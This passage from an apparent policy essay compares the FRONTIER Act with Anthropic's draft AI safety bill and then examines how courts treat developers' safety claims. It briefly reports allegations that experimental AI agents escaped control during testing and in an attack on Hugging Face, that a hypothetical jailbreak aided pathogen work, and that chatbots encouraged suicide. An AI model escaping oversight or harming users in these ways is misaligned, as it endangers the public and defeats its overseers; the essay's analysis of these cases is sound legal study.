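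This goes further than the de novo review that some agency decisions receive, because there is no agency decision to review. The department's scientists would have to rely on their evidence alone. A case as thin as the Pentagon's four-page memo on Claude would probably fail quickly, but a sound case might too if the best evidence for it was still inside the company.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended this design in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He wanted courts to act quickly in emergencies, as they can with urgent workplace dangers.

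The workplace comparison is fair but incomplete. Under the federal workplace safety law, the Labor Secretary has to ask a district court to restrain an imminent danger, and the court can issue an order lasting up to five days without first hearing from the employer. But Congress has also let agencies act without going to court. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX by emergency order three days after the second crash.

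Mowshowitz thinks the second approach suits frontier AI. In his view, weighing costs against benefits makes sense for ordinary dangers such as workplace hazards, but a mistake with a frontier model could be permanent. He wants a formal power to take a model down first, with a quick challenge in court afterwards.

### What each mistake would cost

An official or a judge who has to decide on a block can make two mistakes. Blocking a harmless model wastes money and withholds something useful, while leaving a dangerous model in use risks a disaster. Let p be the probability that the model will cause a catastrophe if nobody blocks it. Let C be the cost of a wrongful block and H the harm of a wrongful release. The expected losses are:

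- p × H if the model stays available;
- (1 − p) × C if the government blocks it.

Blocking is the cheaper choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C. Rearranging gives p > C/(C + H).

Suppose a wrongful block costs $2 billion (C) and a catastrophe costs $50 billion (H). The threshold, C/(C + H), is then 2/52, or about 4%. "More likely than not" would be the right threshold only if the two mistakes were equally bad, because the formula equals one half only when C equals H.

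Suppose that an evaluator finds a jailbreak that gets a widely used model to help with several steps in making a pathogen. The Commerce Department's scientists put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%. The developer's scientists put it at 1%, because they think the model's answers add little to what is in textbooks. If the department is right, leaving the model available has an expected cost of $5 billion and blocking it $1.8 billion. If the developer is right, the figures are $0.5 billion and $1.98 billion, and the government should leave it available.

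Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can issue a provisional order that day. At the hearing, the developer argues for 1% and the Secretary explains why 10% is more realistic. A judge reviewing the final order asks whether the Secretary addressed the developer's evidence and gave a reasonable explanation. If so, the order will probably stand, even if the judge would have sided with the developer.

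Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays available while the department prepares its petition and the judge considers it. Even if the judge finds the department's scientists more convincing than the developer's, the result depends on exactly what the department has to prove. The usual standard in civil cases is "more likely than not". If the department has to prove that a catastrophe will happen, a 10% chance isn't nearly enough, and the judge would leave the model available even though blocking it would reduce the expected loss by $3.2 billion. If the department only has to prove that the model poses a foreseeable and imminent risk, a judge who accepts the 10% estimate could rule for the department.

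The second reading seems better because the draft requires the risk to be foreseeable and imminent but does not require the catastrophe to be probable, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). But a developer's lawyers would surely argue for the other reading, and the word "imminent" gives them some support.

The example also shows that deference and the threshold for action are separate choices, though much of the argument over the two texts treats them as one. Congress could keep an independent judge, as Anthropic wants, and still tell the judge to block a model if the chance of a catastrophe more likely than not exceeds 4%, or some other figure. It could also give the decision to the Secretary and set a high threshold.

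### What the formula leaves out

The 4% threshold depends heavily on the assumed harm. If the harm is $1 billion, the minimum property damage that counts as a catastrophe under either bill, the threshold rises to 67%, and the government should block the model only if disaster is quite likely. If the harm is $5 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.04%, and almost any frontier model might fail. So people who disagree about the worst harm AI could do will disagree about nearly every order, however good the tests are.

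The formula also assumes that blocking the model prevents the harm, which may not be true if a rival sells a model with the same abilities or someone has already stolen a copy. If blocking the model would prevent only half the expected harm, the threshold in the example rises from about 4% to about 7%.

It also doesn't account for time. If the department's 10% risk is spread evenly over a year, every month spent waiting for a ruling adds roughly $0.4 billion in expected harm. Delay also costs the developer money, since a 135-day block does more damage than a three-week one. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict a model for only certain users or purposes, which can reduce that damage. In the example, the Secretary could perhaps block only biology questions. A cheaper block makes sense at a lower probability of harm.

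The formula's most serious omission is politics. It takes p as given, but under the FRONTIER Act someone who answers to the president would estimate it. A Secretary who wants to hurt a company could choose the highest estimate that a court would call reasonable. A wrongful block also costs more if other developers conclude that they must please the administration to stay in business. Nobody knows how large this added cost is, but it is more than zero. If it raised C from $2 billion to $10 billion, the threshold would be 17% (10/60).

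Both proposals also fail to require weighing the danger of leaving a model available against the harm of blocking it. The FRONTIER Act requires a finding about the model's danger. The Secretary can consider the downsides of blocking the model but does not have to weigh them in that finding. Anthropic's draft requires the judge to consider the harm of blocking. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm to the public of leaving the model available. Calvin is right that this is lopsided, since a judge deciding on an ordinary injunction weighs the harm on both sides. A judge who had just found a risk of 50 deaths would probably consider it anyway, but a losing developer could cite the omission on appeal.

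### Who may examine the model

Both proposals rely on independent evaluators to find dangerous models, and in both the developer hires the evaluator. They differ on who may serve as an evaluator.

Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators would need a license from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its test methods and staff qualifications for approval. It would lose the license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Only the largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire one of these evaluators.

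The evaluator would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment to check the results. If the evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary.

The standard these evaluators apply is looser than it first appears. They have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Under a literal reading, a model with $20 billion in expected benefits would pass even if it had a 30% chance of causing a $50 billion catastrophe, because the expected harm is only $15 billion. An evaluator would probably balk at that, and the Under Secretary's rules could require more caution. The bill also protects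 licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so they have one less reason to be careful.

Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators too would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

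Self-certification would avoid some problems with licensing. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for writing the licensing rules, and developers then have up to a year after the government licenses the first evaluator with room for a client. The first assessments might therefore not start until 18 months after the bill became law, when several generations of models would already have been released and replaced. An administration could also misuse licensing, for instance by declaring an evaluator's methods obsolete because the evaluator had criticized a favored company. But an evaluator could sue if it lost its license, while under self-certification nobody could do much about a registered evaluator that was merely ineffective.

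Weak evaluators would do more damage under Anthropic's draft than under the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz points out that the evaluator is likely to be the government's only source of information from inside the developer. A thin report may be enough for an official to block a model on a preliminary determination under the FRONTIER Act, but it would not be enough for a department to win a trial against the developer's own engineers, as Anthropic's draft would require.

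The table sets out the main differences.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who blocks a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| When the block starts | When the developer receives the provisional order | When the judge orders it |
| What the government must show | "Adequate evidence", at a hearing run by the Secretary | A foreseeable and imminent risk, in court |
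| What the judge does | Checks a final order for reasonableness | Decides every question without deference |
| Cost of blocking | Not part of the required finding | The judge must consider it |
| Evaluators | Licensed, with approved methods | Registered and self-certified |

### Would dangerous models be harder to stop?

The critics' best argument is that Anthropic's draft would block other ways of suspending a model while making the one that remains slow. According to Stanciuc, the draft bars any other federal agency or official from suspending a model. Hashim adds that, unlike the FRONTIER Act, it is written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get. A law like this might also give OpenAI a new defense against California's lawsuit.

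The government would have to make its case using evidence from an evaluator that the developer chose, and the developer could keep selling the model until it lost the case. A company with a dangerous product and good lawyers would have good reason to ask for more time. Under the assumptions in the example, the public would suffer most of the harm from that delay.

*一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), a Chinese analysis of the draft, adds that no publicly known AI safety incident would have met the draft's threshold. This point is weaker as an argument against Anthropic in particular, because the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures. Both texts also concern the risk of such harm rather than harm that has already happened, so an incident that hurt nobody could still reveal a risk large enough to qualify.

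Anthropic disputes part of the criticism. Cimino said the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. If he is right, officials could still do what they did in June, and the draft would be less of an obstacle than its critics fear, though it would also give Anthropic less protection than the company may have hoped for.

### Could the Secretary punish a company?

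People who fear the FRONTIER Act can point to how the Commerce Department and the Pentagon treated Anthropic this year. The bill would give the Commerce Secretary a stronger power than the one the department used in June, including the power to stop a company from using a model internally or developing it further. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

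A vindictive Secretary could harm a company without winning in court. A 45-day suspension just before a product launch or a stock offering could cost the company billions, and no judge could ordinarily review the order in that time. Threatening a suspension might be enough. If the Secretary issued a final order, judges would decide only whether it was reasonable, and the case would go to the circuit that sided with the Pentagon in September. This could happen to any company, including one that a future administration of the other party disliked.

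The bill does give developers some protection. The Secretary must send every order to Congress within three days, explain its basis and lift it once the stated conditions are met. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. Section 8 would also become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue if an official tried another way. But this rule covers only restrictions imposed for that reason, so officials who said they were enforcing export policy or keeping a model from foreign spies could argue that section 8 did not apply.

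Mowshowitz, one of the draft's harshest critics, also takes the danger of abuse seriously, especially abuse through threats, but he still thinks Anthropic put its business interests first. When the company published the policy framework behind the draft, it was preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court, according to TNW's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Those circumstances explain why Anthropic might want judges in control, but they don't make its worry about abuse wrong, and any other developer in its position would have come to share it.

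Judging by the example, the FRONTIER Act handles a real emergency better, because the Secretary can act the same day. Its weakness is that there is no court review for up to 45 days, or ever if no final order follows. Congress could fix this without adopting Anthropic's design by letting the Secretary act at once but requiring the department to justify keeping the block in place within, say, a week, before a judge who would not defer to it. The public would be protected while the judge decided, and a Secretary acting on a grudge would have to produce evidence in days rather than months.

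### Where the two texts stand

Anthropic began to retreat within days of the leak. Cimino said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. He wanted to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. He agreed that the bar for blocking could not be so high that the government never used the power, but he offered further discussion rather than new wording. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds for catastrophe.

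At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlined a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law should not shield a company from lawsuits. His position on state law is hard to reconcile with the October draft, which would displace state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. However, the essay is only an outline and does not specify who would have to prove what to whom.

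The FRONTIER Act would displace mostly the same state laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the Act's targets. In October the Act was still the main AI safety bill before Congress. Any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the Act's sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

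## How developers' safety claims are treated in lawsuits

Both federal proposals are meant to stop a model before it does harm. A person hurt by a model can sue the developer, and a state attorney general can often sue without waiting for an injury. No agency has approved the developer's safety claim in these cases. A jury, or sometimes a judge, decides what the evidence shows and owes the developer no deference. The developer still has an advantage, because the plaintiff normally has to prove the case and most of the evidence is in the developer's files.

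### Carelessness, defects and deception

In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm.

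Suppose a developer could monitor all its training runs for $5 million a year. Its internal risk assessment estimates a 2% chance each year that an unmonitored agent escapes, with likely damage of $500 million. If monitoring would prevent the escape, the expected loss (P × L) is $10 million a year, which is more than monitoring costs, so it was negligent not to monitor. Jurors seldom do this calculation, but lawyers argue in these terms, and here the plaintiff's lawyers could take the figures from the developer's own safety document.

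In a product liability case, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. Many states consider a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm, or if the product is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, rely partly on the second test in their lawsuit, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Safety claims shape what customers expect, so a company that tells parents its chatbot is suitable for teenagers makes it easier to argue that a dangerous answer was a defect.

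Deception cases address developers' safety claims most directly. The usual test is whether a statement was likely to mislead reasonable people about something that mattered to them, and a state generally doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Courts excuse vague boasts as "puffery", which might cover "our model is safe" but would not cover a specific claim such as "we monitor every test".

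A developer sued over a system card may argue that the card contributes to scientific debate, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising. Nike made a similar argument when an activist sued it, accusing it of lying about conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that a company's factual statements about its own operations can count as commercial speech, even in press releases and letters. Companies can also face charges for misleading investors about safety. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle federal charges that it had misled investors about the 737 MAX's safety after the first crash. It did not admit or deny the findings.

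### One document, two uses

Almost anything in a developer's safety files can help either side.

| In the files | The developer's argument | The plaintiff's argument |
|---|---|---|
| A test in which 2% of answers to users in crisis were unsafe | We looked for the problem and measured it | You knew, and released the model anyway |
| A published promise to monitor every experiment | We had a serious safety program | You broke the promise |
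| Staff objections to a shortened test | Managers heard the objections and weighed them | Your own experts warned you |
| A favorable report by an outside evaluator | Independent experts agreed with us | You chose what to show them |

A safety framework is a legal risk for its developer because it often commits the developer to more than the law requires. Courts usually let a jury hear that a company broke its own rules but don't treat those rules as the legal standard of care, since that would punish companies for setting high standards. Evidence law also partly protects companies that make safety improvements after an accident. In federal court, a plaintiff can't use such an improvement to prove that the company was negligent or its product defective. California's rule is narrower and doesn't apply to strict product liability claims.

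Plaintiffs can get a developer's internal files through discovery, in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The National Law Review expects plaintiffs in the ChatGPT cases to ask for internal safety evaluations, model cards and red-teaming records. They could therefore see more of a developer's test data than California's officials can demand under SB 53. To avoid such disclosure, some companies will have lawyers run sensitive investigations so that the results are privileged, which would also hide them from other researchers.

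### The states against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while the company undermined safety for profit (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). They also allege that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and has encouraged suicide and violence.

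OpenAI said it has built protections for children into ChatGPT. On rogue agents, it said a review had found nothing comparable to the July attack on Hugging Face. Fortune noted that all the allegations may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections. The watchdog group Common Sense Media has since said that some of those protections don't work as intended.

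Arkansas wants OpenAI to pay $10,000 per violation, plus $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). If a judge counted 100,000 misled users as separate violations, the basic fine would be $1 billion, whereas SB 53 caps the penalty for a false statement at $1 million. Judges have a lot of freedom in counting violations, so the actual fine could be far lower. Arkansas also wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work, which would have a county judge doing the job of a licensing agency without its staff.

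Florida sued OpenAI in June. Its complaint claims deception, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Florida alleges that OpenAI spent one week evaluating its GPT-4o model and that Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted longer. It also alleges that the company's preparedness team later called the process "squeezed", according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. If Florida can prove this, OpenAI's own experts would be the state's best witnesses. Texas sued in October, as Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reported.

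California's suit of November 16 is the most relevant to frontier safety, because it concerns how OpenAI described its experiments. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that:

- OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight;
- in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped;
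- it failed to follow its own internal policies;
- it recently admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", so it has not yet had to prove any of them. The difference between "ignored" and "missed" would matter a lot in a negligence case, because ignoring a warning is more blameworthy than overlooking it. It may matter less for deception, because if OpenAI did promise constant oversight, either version suggests that the promise was false.

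In its complaint, California also uses OpenAI's candor against it, noting that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general similarly quoted Altman's recent remark that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". California's argument is stronger than Iowa's because it pairs the warnings with assurances that OpenAI had the danger under control, and it is hard to accuse a company of deceiving people if it has only warned them.

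Private groups can sue under the same California statute. In November, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The nonprofits want a court order, not damages. Unlike the attorney general, they have to show that they lost money or property. The California Supreme Court made that easier in 2023, when it held that an organization can count staff time diverted to deal with a threat to its mission as such a loss.

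### What the chatbot makers knew

The most useful ruling so far on a company's knowledge is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued after her 14-year-old, who had become attached to a chatbot, died by suicide. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. She let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

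The judge also kept Google in the case. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, which represented the mother, the judge ruled that the mother had sufficiently alleged that Google gave the app's makers significant help and actually knew of the harms inherent in the product. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit at this stage must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that Google knew of the harms. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true.

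In February 2026, the California Superior Court coordinated the Raine case with at least eight others (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequately testing how its "sycophantic design" affects people's mental health (National Law Review). In April, a federal judge ruled only that a related federal suit over a murder-suicide could proceed alongside a state case (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).

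In another case, a woman sued OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI may be right, but the more a developer advertises its ability to spot dangerous users, the harder it will be to argue that it couldn't have spotted one. The trial consultant Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat even unexpected AI behavior as foreseeable, and advises companies to document their controls.

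### Why following the rules is rarely enough

A developer that is sued will probably argue that it followed industry practice. Since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), courts have treated industry practice as evidence of care, but usually not as a complete defense. In that case, two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast ran into a gale in March 1928, and the barges sank. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed weather reports that had sent other tugs into harbor. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable even though he believed most tug companies did not supply radios. He reasoned that a whole industry may lag behind in adopting new devices.

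*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards, such as the AI risk framework from the federal standards body NIST, already have legal force because courts consider them when deciding what care was reasonable. That is true, but a jury can still find a standard too weak. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, even though carrying them was not industry custom. Radios were cheap compared with the cargo, as *Catastrophic Liability* points out. Medicine is the main exception to the rule that custom doesn't settle what care is owed, because many courts let doctors' customary practice define it. No court seems to have extended that trust to software companies. Custom is also poor evidence of care when it is only the practice of about five competing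 companies, since each has a commercial reason to keep it loose.

Obeying the law helps a defendant more than following custom does, but neither settles the case. Section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, treats a product that violates a safety statute or regulation as defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses. If the product complies, the jury should take that into account but may still find the product defective.

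Under the institute's commentary, compliance with a rule should be conclusive only in rare cases. The rule should be recent and address the exact issue in dispute, and the court should be confident that the process behind it was thorough and expert. These conditions resemble the *Skidmore* factors. SB 53 would probably not meet them, because a developer can comply without reaching any particular level of safety.

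### Twenty hours or 1,200

A company has a stronger defense if a federal agency has examined its product and federal law displaces state claims. A 1976 statute, for example, bars states from imposing medical device safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In two cases about Medtronic devices, the Supreme Court applied that statute differently depending on whether the agency had reviewed the device for safety.

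In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared it as substantially equivalent to devices already on the market, a review that took an average of 20 hours. All nine Supreme Court justices let her sue over the design, because the agency had compared the pacemaker with older ones without requiring any particular design. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst inside a patient's artery. The FDA had given the catheter full premarket approval, a review that took about 1,200 hours on average. The Court ruled 8–1 that the approval barred the patient's claims. Patients can still sue over an approved device if the company breaks the FDA's rules.

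The legal test was whether the FDA had imposed requirements on the particular device, not how many hours it had spent on the review. The Court found that the long review had imposed such requirements, because the company then had to make the device almost exactly as approved. Justice Antonin Scalia added that a jury sees the patient a device has injured but not the patients it has helped. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented because she thought Congress had passed the statute to protect patients from dangerous devices and had not meant to take away their right to sue.

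The FDA examines new drugs at least as closely as medical devices, yet patients can usually sue over a drug's warnings. Congress never banned state requirements for prescription drugs as it did for devices, and manufacturers can often strengthen a warning without waiting for the agency. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost her arm to gangrene after an injection of an anti-nausea drug went wrong. The drug's FDA-approved label warned of the danger, but a jury found the warning too weak, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict 6–3. Wyeth, the manufacturer, could have avoided liability only with "clear evidence" that the FDA would have refused a stronger warning. The Court noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that manufacturers knew more about their own products.

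*Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) explained what "clear evidence" means. More than 500 patients said that Merck's osteoporosis drug Fosamax had caused their thigh bones to break. Merck replied that the FDA had rejected a warning it proposed. The Court held that a manufacturer must show a judge, rather than a jury, that it fully informed the agency of the reasons for the warning and that the agency then said it would not approve that warning.

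On this reasoning, an approval protects a company only against claims the regulator could have assessed. Suppose a federal agency had approved Anthropic's models in February 2026, under a law like the one for drugs, without learning of the contractor gap. If someone had used the gap to do harm, the approval should not have blocked a lawsuit over the harm.

No AI developer has a defense of this kind yet. The voluntary federal review of GPT-5.6 in June would be a weak basis for one, because it does not seem to have set lasting requirements for the model's design.

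### When judges accept the paperwork

The formal rules suggest that courts will look behind a company's policies. Research on employment law gives some reason to doubt it. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), the sociologist Lauren Edelman and four colleagues studied a random sample of about 1,000 federal decisions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They recorded how judges treated employers' anti-harassment policies, grievance procedures and similar structures, and distinguished three responses:

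- reference, in which the judge mentions the structure;
- relevance, in which the judge treats it as bearing on whether the employer discriminated;
- deference, in which the judge infers fair treatment from its existence without asking whether it works.

All three became more common over the period. Judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little clout and when the legal theory required them to assess something about the employer they couldn't directly observe. An AI company's safety culture is also hard to observe. A judge may find it easier to see that a developer has a framework, a red team and a safety committee than to tell whether any of them could stop a release.

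The study has limits. It relied on written opinions, so it missed cases that settled or ended without one, and a judge may have examined a policy carefully without describing this in the opinion. Employers may also have had better policies by the 1990s. The law also changed in 1998, when the Supreme Court let employers defend against some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment. This gave judges a reason to mention these policies more often. Nobody has run a similar study on AI cases because there are too few decisions to count. The study supports a modest prediction that some judges will come to accept safety paperwork as proof of safety unless the plaintiff's lawyers show them how the company used it.

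### Should passing an audit protect a developer?

Some legislators want to give developers more certainty about their liability. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, proposed having state-approved private bodies certify AI models and giving certified developers an advantage in injury suits. In the US Senate, Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers who publish a model card and design specifications from some suits over mistakes that professionals such as doctors make with AI. Ohio has had a comparable law for data breaches since 2018. A company sued over a breach has a defense if its security program reasonably follows a recognized standard, and a court can check for itself whether the program does.

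The effect of a law protecting audited developers from liability would depend on its form. Requiring the jury to presume that an audited developer took reasonable care would change little in a negligence case, because the plaintiff already has the burden of proof. The presumption would matter more if the law also demanded unusually strong evidence to overcome it. A complete defense would be far more powerful, because the case would end once the developer produced its audit certificate.

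Scalia's point about juries is a good argument for some protection from liability. Jurors judge a decision after it has gone wrong, and each state may reach a different view of what was reasonable. A shield could also get developers to accept deeper audits than any legislature has managed to require. A developer that now hesitates to write down a bad test result might show it to an auditor if doing so would protect the company later.

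One argument against a liability shield for audited developers is that injured people would lose their claims because of an audit they had no part in. The public would also lose information. In *Wyeth*, the Supreme Court noted that lawsuits uncover unknown hazards and give manufacturers a reason to disclose risks promptly, and few plaintiffs would reach discovery if a certificate ended the case first. An audit may also be out of date by the time someone is hurt.

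The value of a passed audit as evidence of care depends on how often the auditor fails careless developers. Suppose that 20% of developers are careless and that every careful one passes. If a strict auditor fails 80% of the careless developers, about 5% of those who pass are careless (0.04/0.84). If a lenient auditor fails only 20% of them, about 17% of those who pass are careless (0.16/0.96), which is close to the original 20%. A pass from the strict auditor is therefore good evidence of care, but a complete defense based on a pass from the lenient one would mostly protect developers from the consequences of choosing a lenient auditor. Developers in Illinois will choose and pay their own auditors.

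Kierans and colleagues suggest learning from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident. They think a similar cap could persuade AI developers to adopt rigorous safety standards. In return for the cap, the Act requires nuclear operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool of money, and it stops them from contesting fault after a serious enough release of radiation. Victims give up the chance of a larger award for a surer payment. A certificate that simply ended lawsuits would take away their chance of an award without making any payment surer.

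If legislators want to shield audited developers from liability, they should probably limit the shield to the model and risk that the auditor examined, and withdraw it if the developer withheld important information, much as *Albrecht* requires a drug company to have fully informed the FDA. They would also have to give injured people an explicit right to prove that the auditor was misled. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court blocked patients from suing a consultant they accused of deceiving the FDA, because policing fraud against the FDA was the FDA's job. Claims that a developer deceived the public should stay outside the shield, since an auditor's approval of a model does not excuse misdescribing it.

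## How judges handle technical questions beyond their knowledge

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. Before release, the developer had reported that the model could not carry out such an attack, citing a test in which it completed only 2 of 50 practice break-ins. The developer's expert, who helped design the test, says it was sound. The hospital's expert suspects that the testers gave the model poor instructions and too little time, but she has never had access to it. The developer has since replaced the model with an updated version, and the judge has never seen a test of this kind.

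The judge doesn't have to take the developer's word and can get help in several ways. Most of these work much better once someone outside the company has examined the old model.

### Screening the experts

In federal court, an expert may testify only if the judge first finds the testimony reliable. This gatekeeping duty comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed an anti-nausea drug for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told judges to examine an expert's methods and suggested five things to consider. Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, part of a science manual for federal judges, go through the list and find each item hard to apply to AI. In the hospital's case, the judge would have to ask:

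- Has anyone tested the method? Baker and Hobart point out that a judge must first decide which part of an AI system is at issue. Here it could be the model alone, or the model with the instructions and software around it.
- Have other scientists reviewed it? Baker and Hobart find it hard to imagine a credible review without access to the data and to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.
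- What is its error rate? The developer knows that the model failed 48 tasks, but not how often a test like this misses an ability that a model has.
- Did any standards control the work? Developers mostly set their own.
- Do other experts accept the method? They may accept practice break-ins in general and still reject this set of 50.

Baker and Hobart give an example of what outside review can find. Stanford researchers built a program that spotted tuberculosis on chest X-rays better than doctors did. Other scientists then found a problem the designers had missed. The program was relying partly on which type of machine had taken the X-ray, since hospitals use portable machines on sicker patients.

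In 2023 the judiciary amended Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony. The amendment clarified that the side offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and properly applies reliable methods. This was already the law, but Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been admitting the testimony and letting the jury decide whether it met these requirements.

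The rule should stop the developer's expert from relying on his job title. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that judges may exclude an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so. But the rule is harder on the hospital, whose expert has no data about the old model. The developer could ask the judge to exclude her testimony for that reason, and the hospital, which has the burden of proof, would then probably lose without a trial. A developer could therefore make outside experts' criticism inadmissible by denying them access to its model.

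The judge therefore needs to deal with access before deciding whether the hospital's expert may testify. Dellefave (2026), a litigator who read the new guide for practical lessons, also expects the parties to prepare for these disputes during discovery. If both experts meet the standard, the jury hears both, and the judge's screening has not settled which is right.

### An expert for the judge

Under Rule 706, a judge can appoint an expert who works for neither side, and both sides may question that expert. This could be the most useful tool in the hospital's case, because a developer that refuses to let its opponent's expert use the model may allow a neutral expert to.

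The neutral expert could give the model better instructions and run the 50 tasks again. If it completed 10, the judge could be confident that the original test understated the model's ability. A model with a true success rate of 4%, as the developer's result suggests, would do that well in only about one in 40,000 runs of the 50 tasks, assuming the tasks were independent. The rerun would not show whether a careful developer would have found this out before release.

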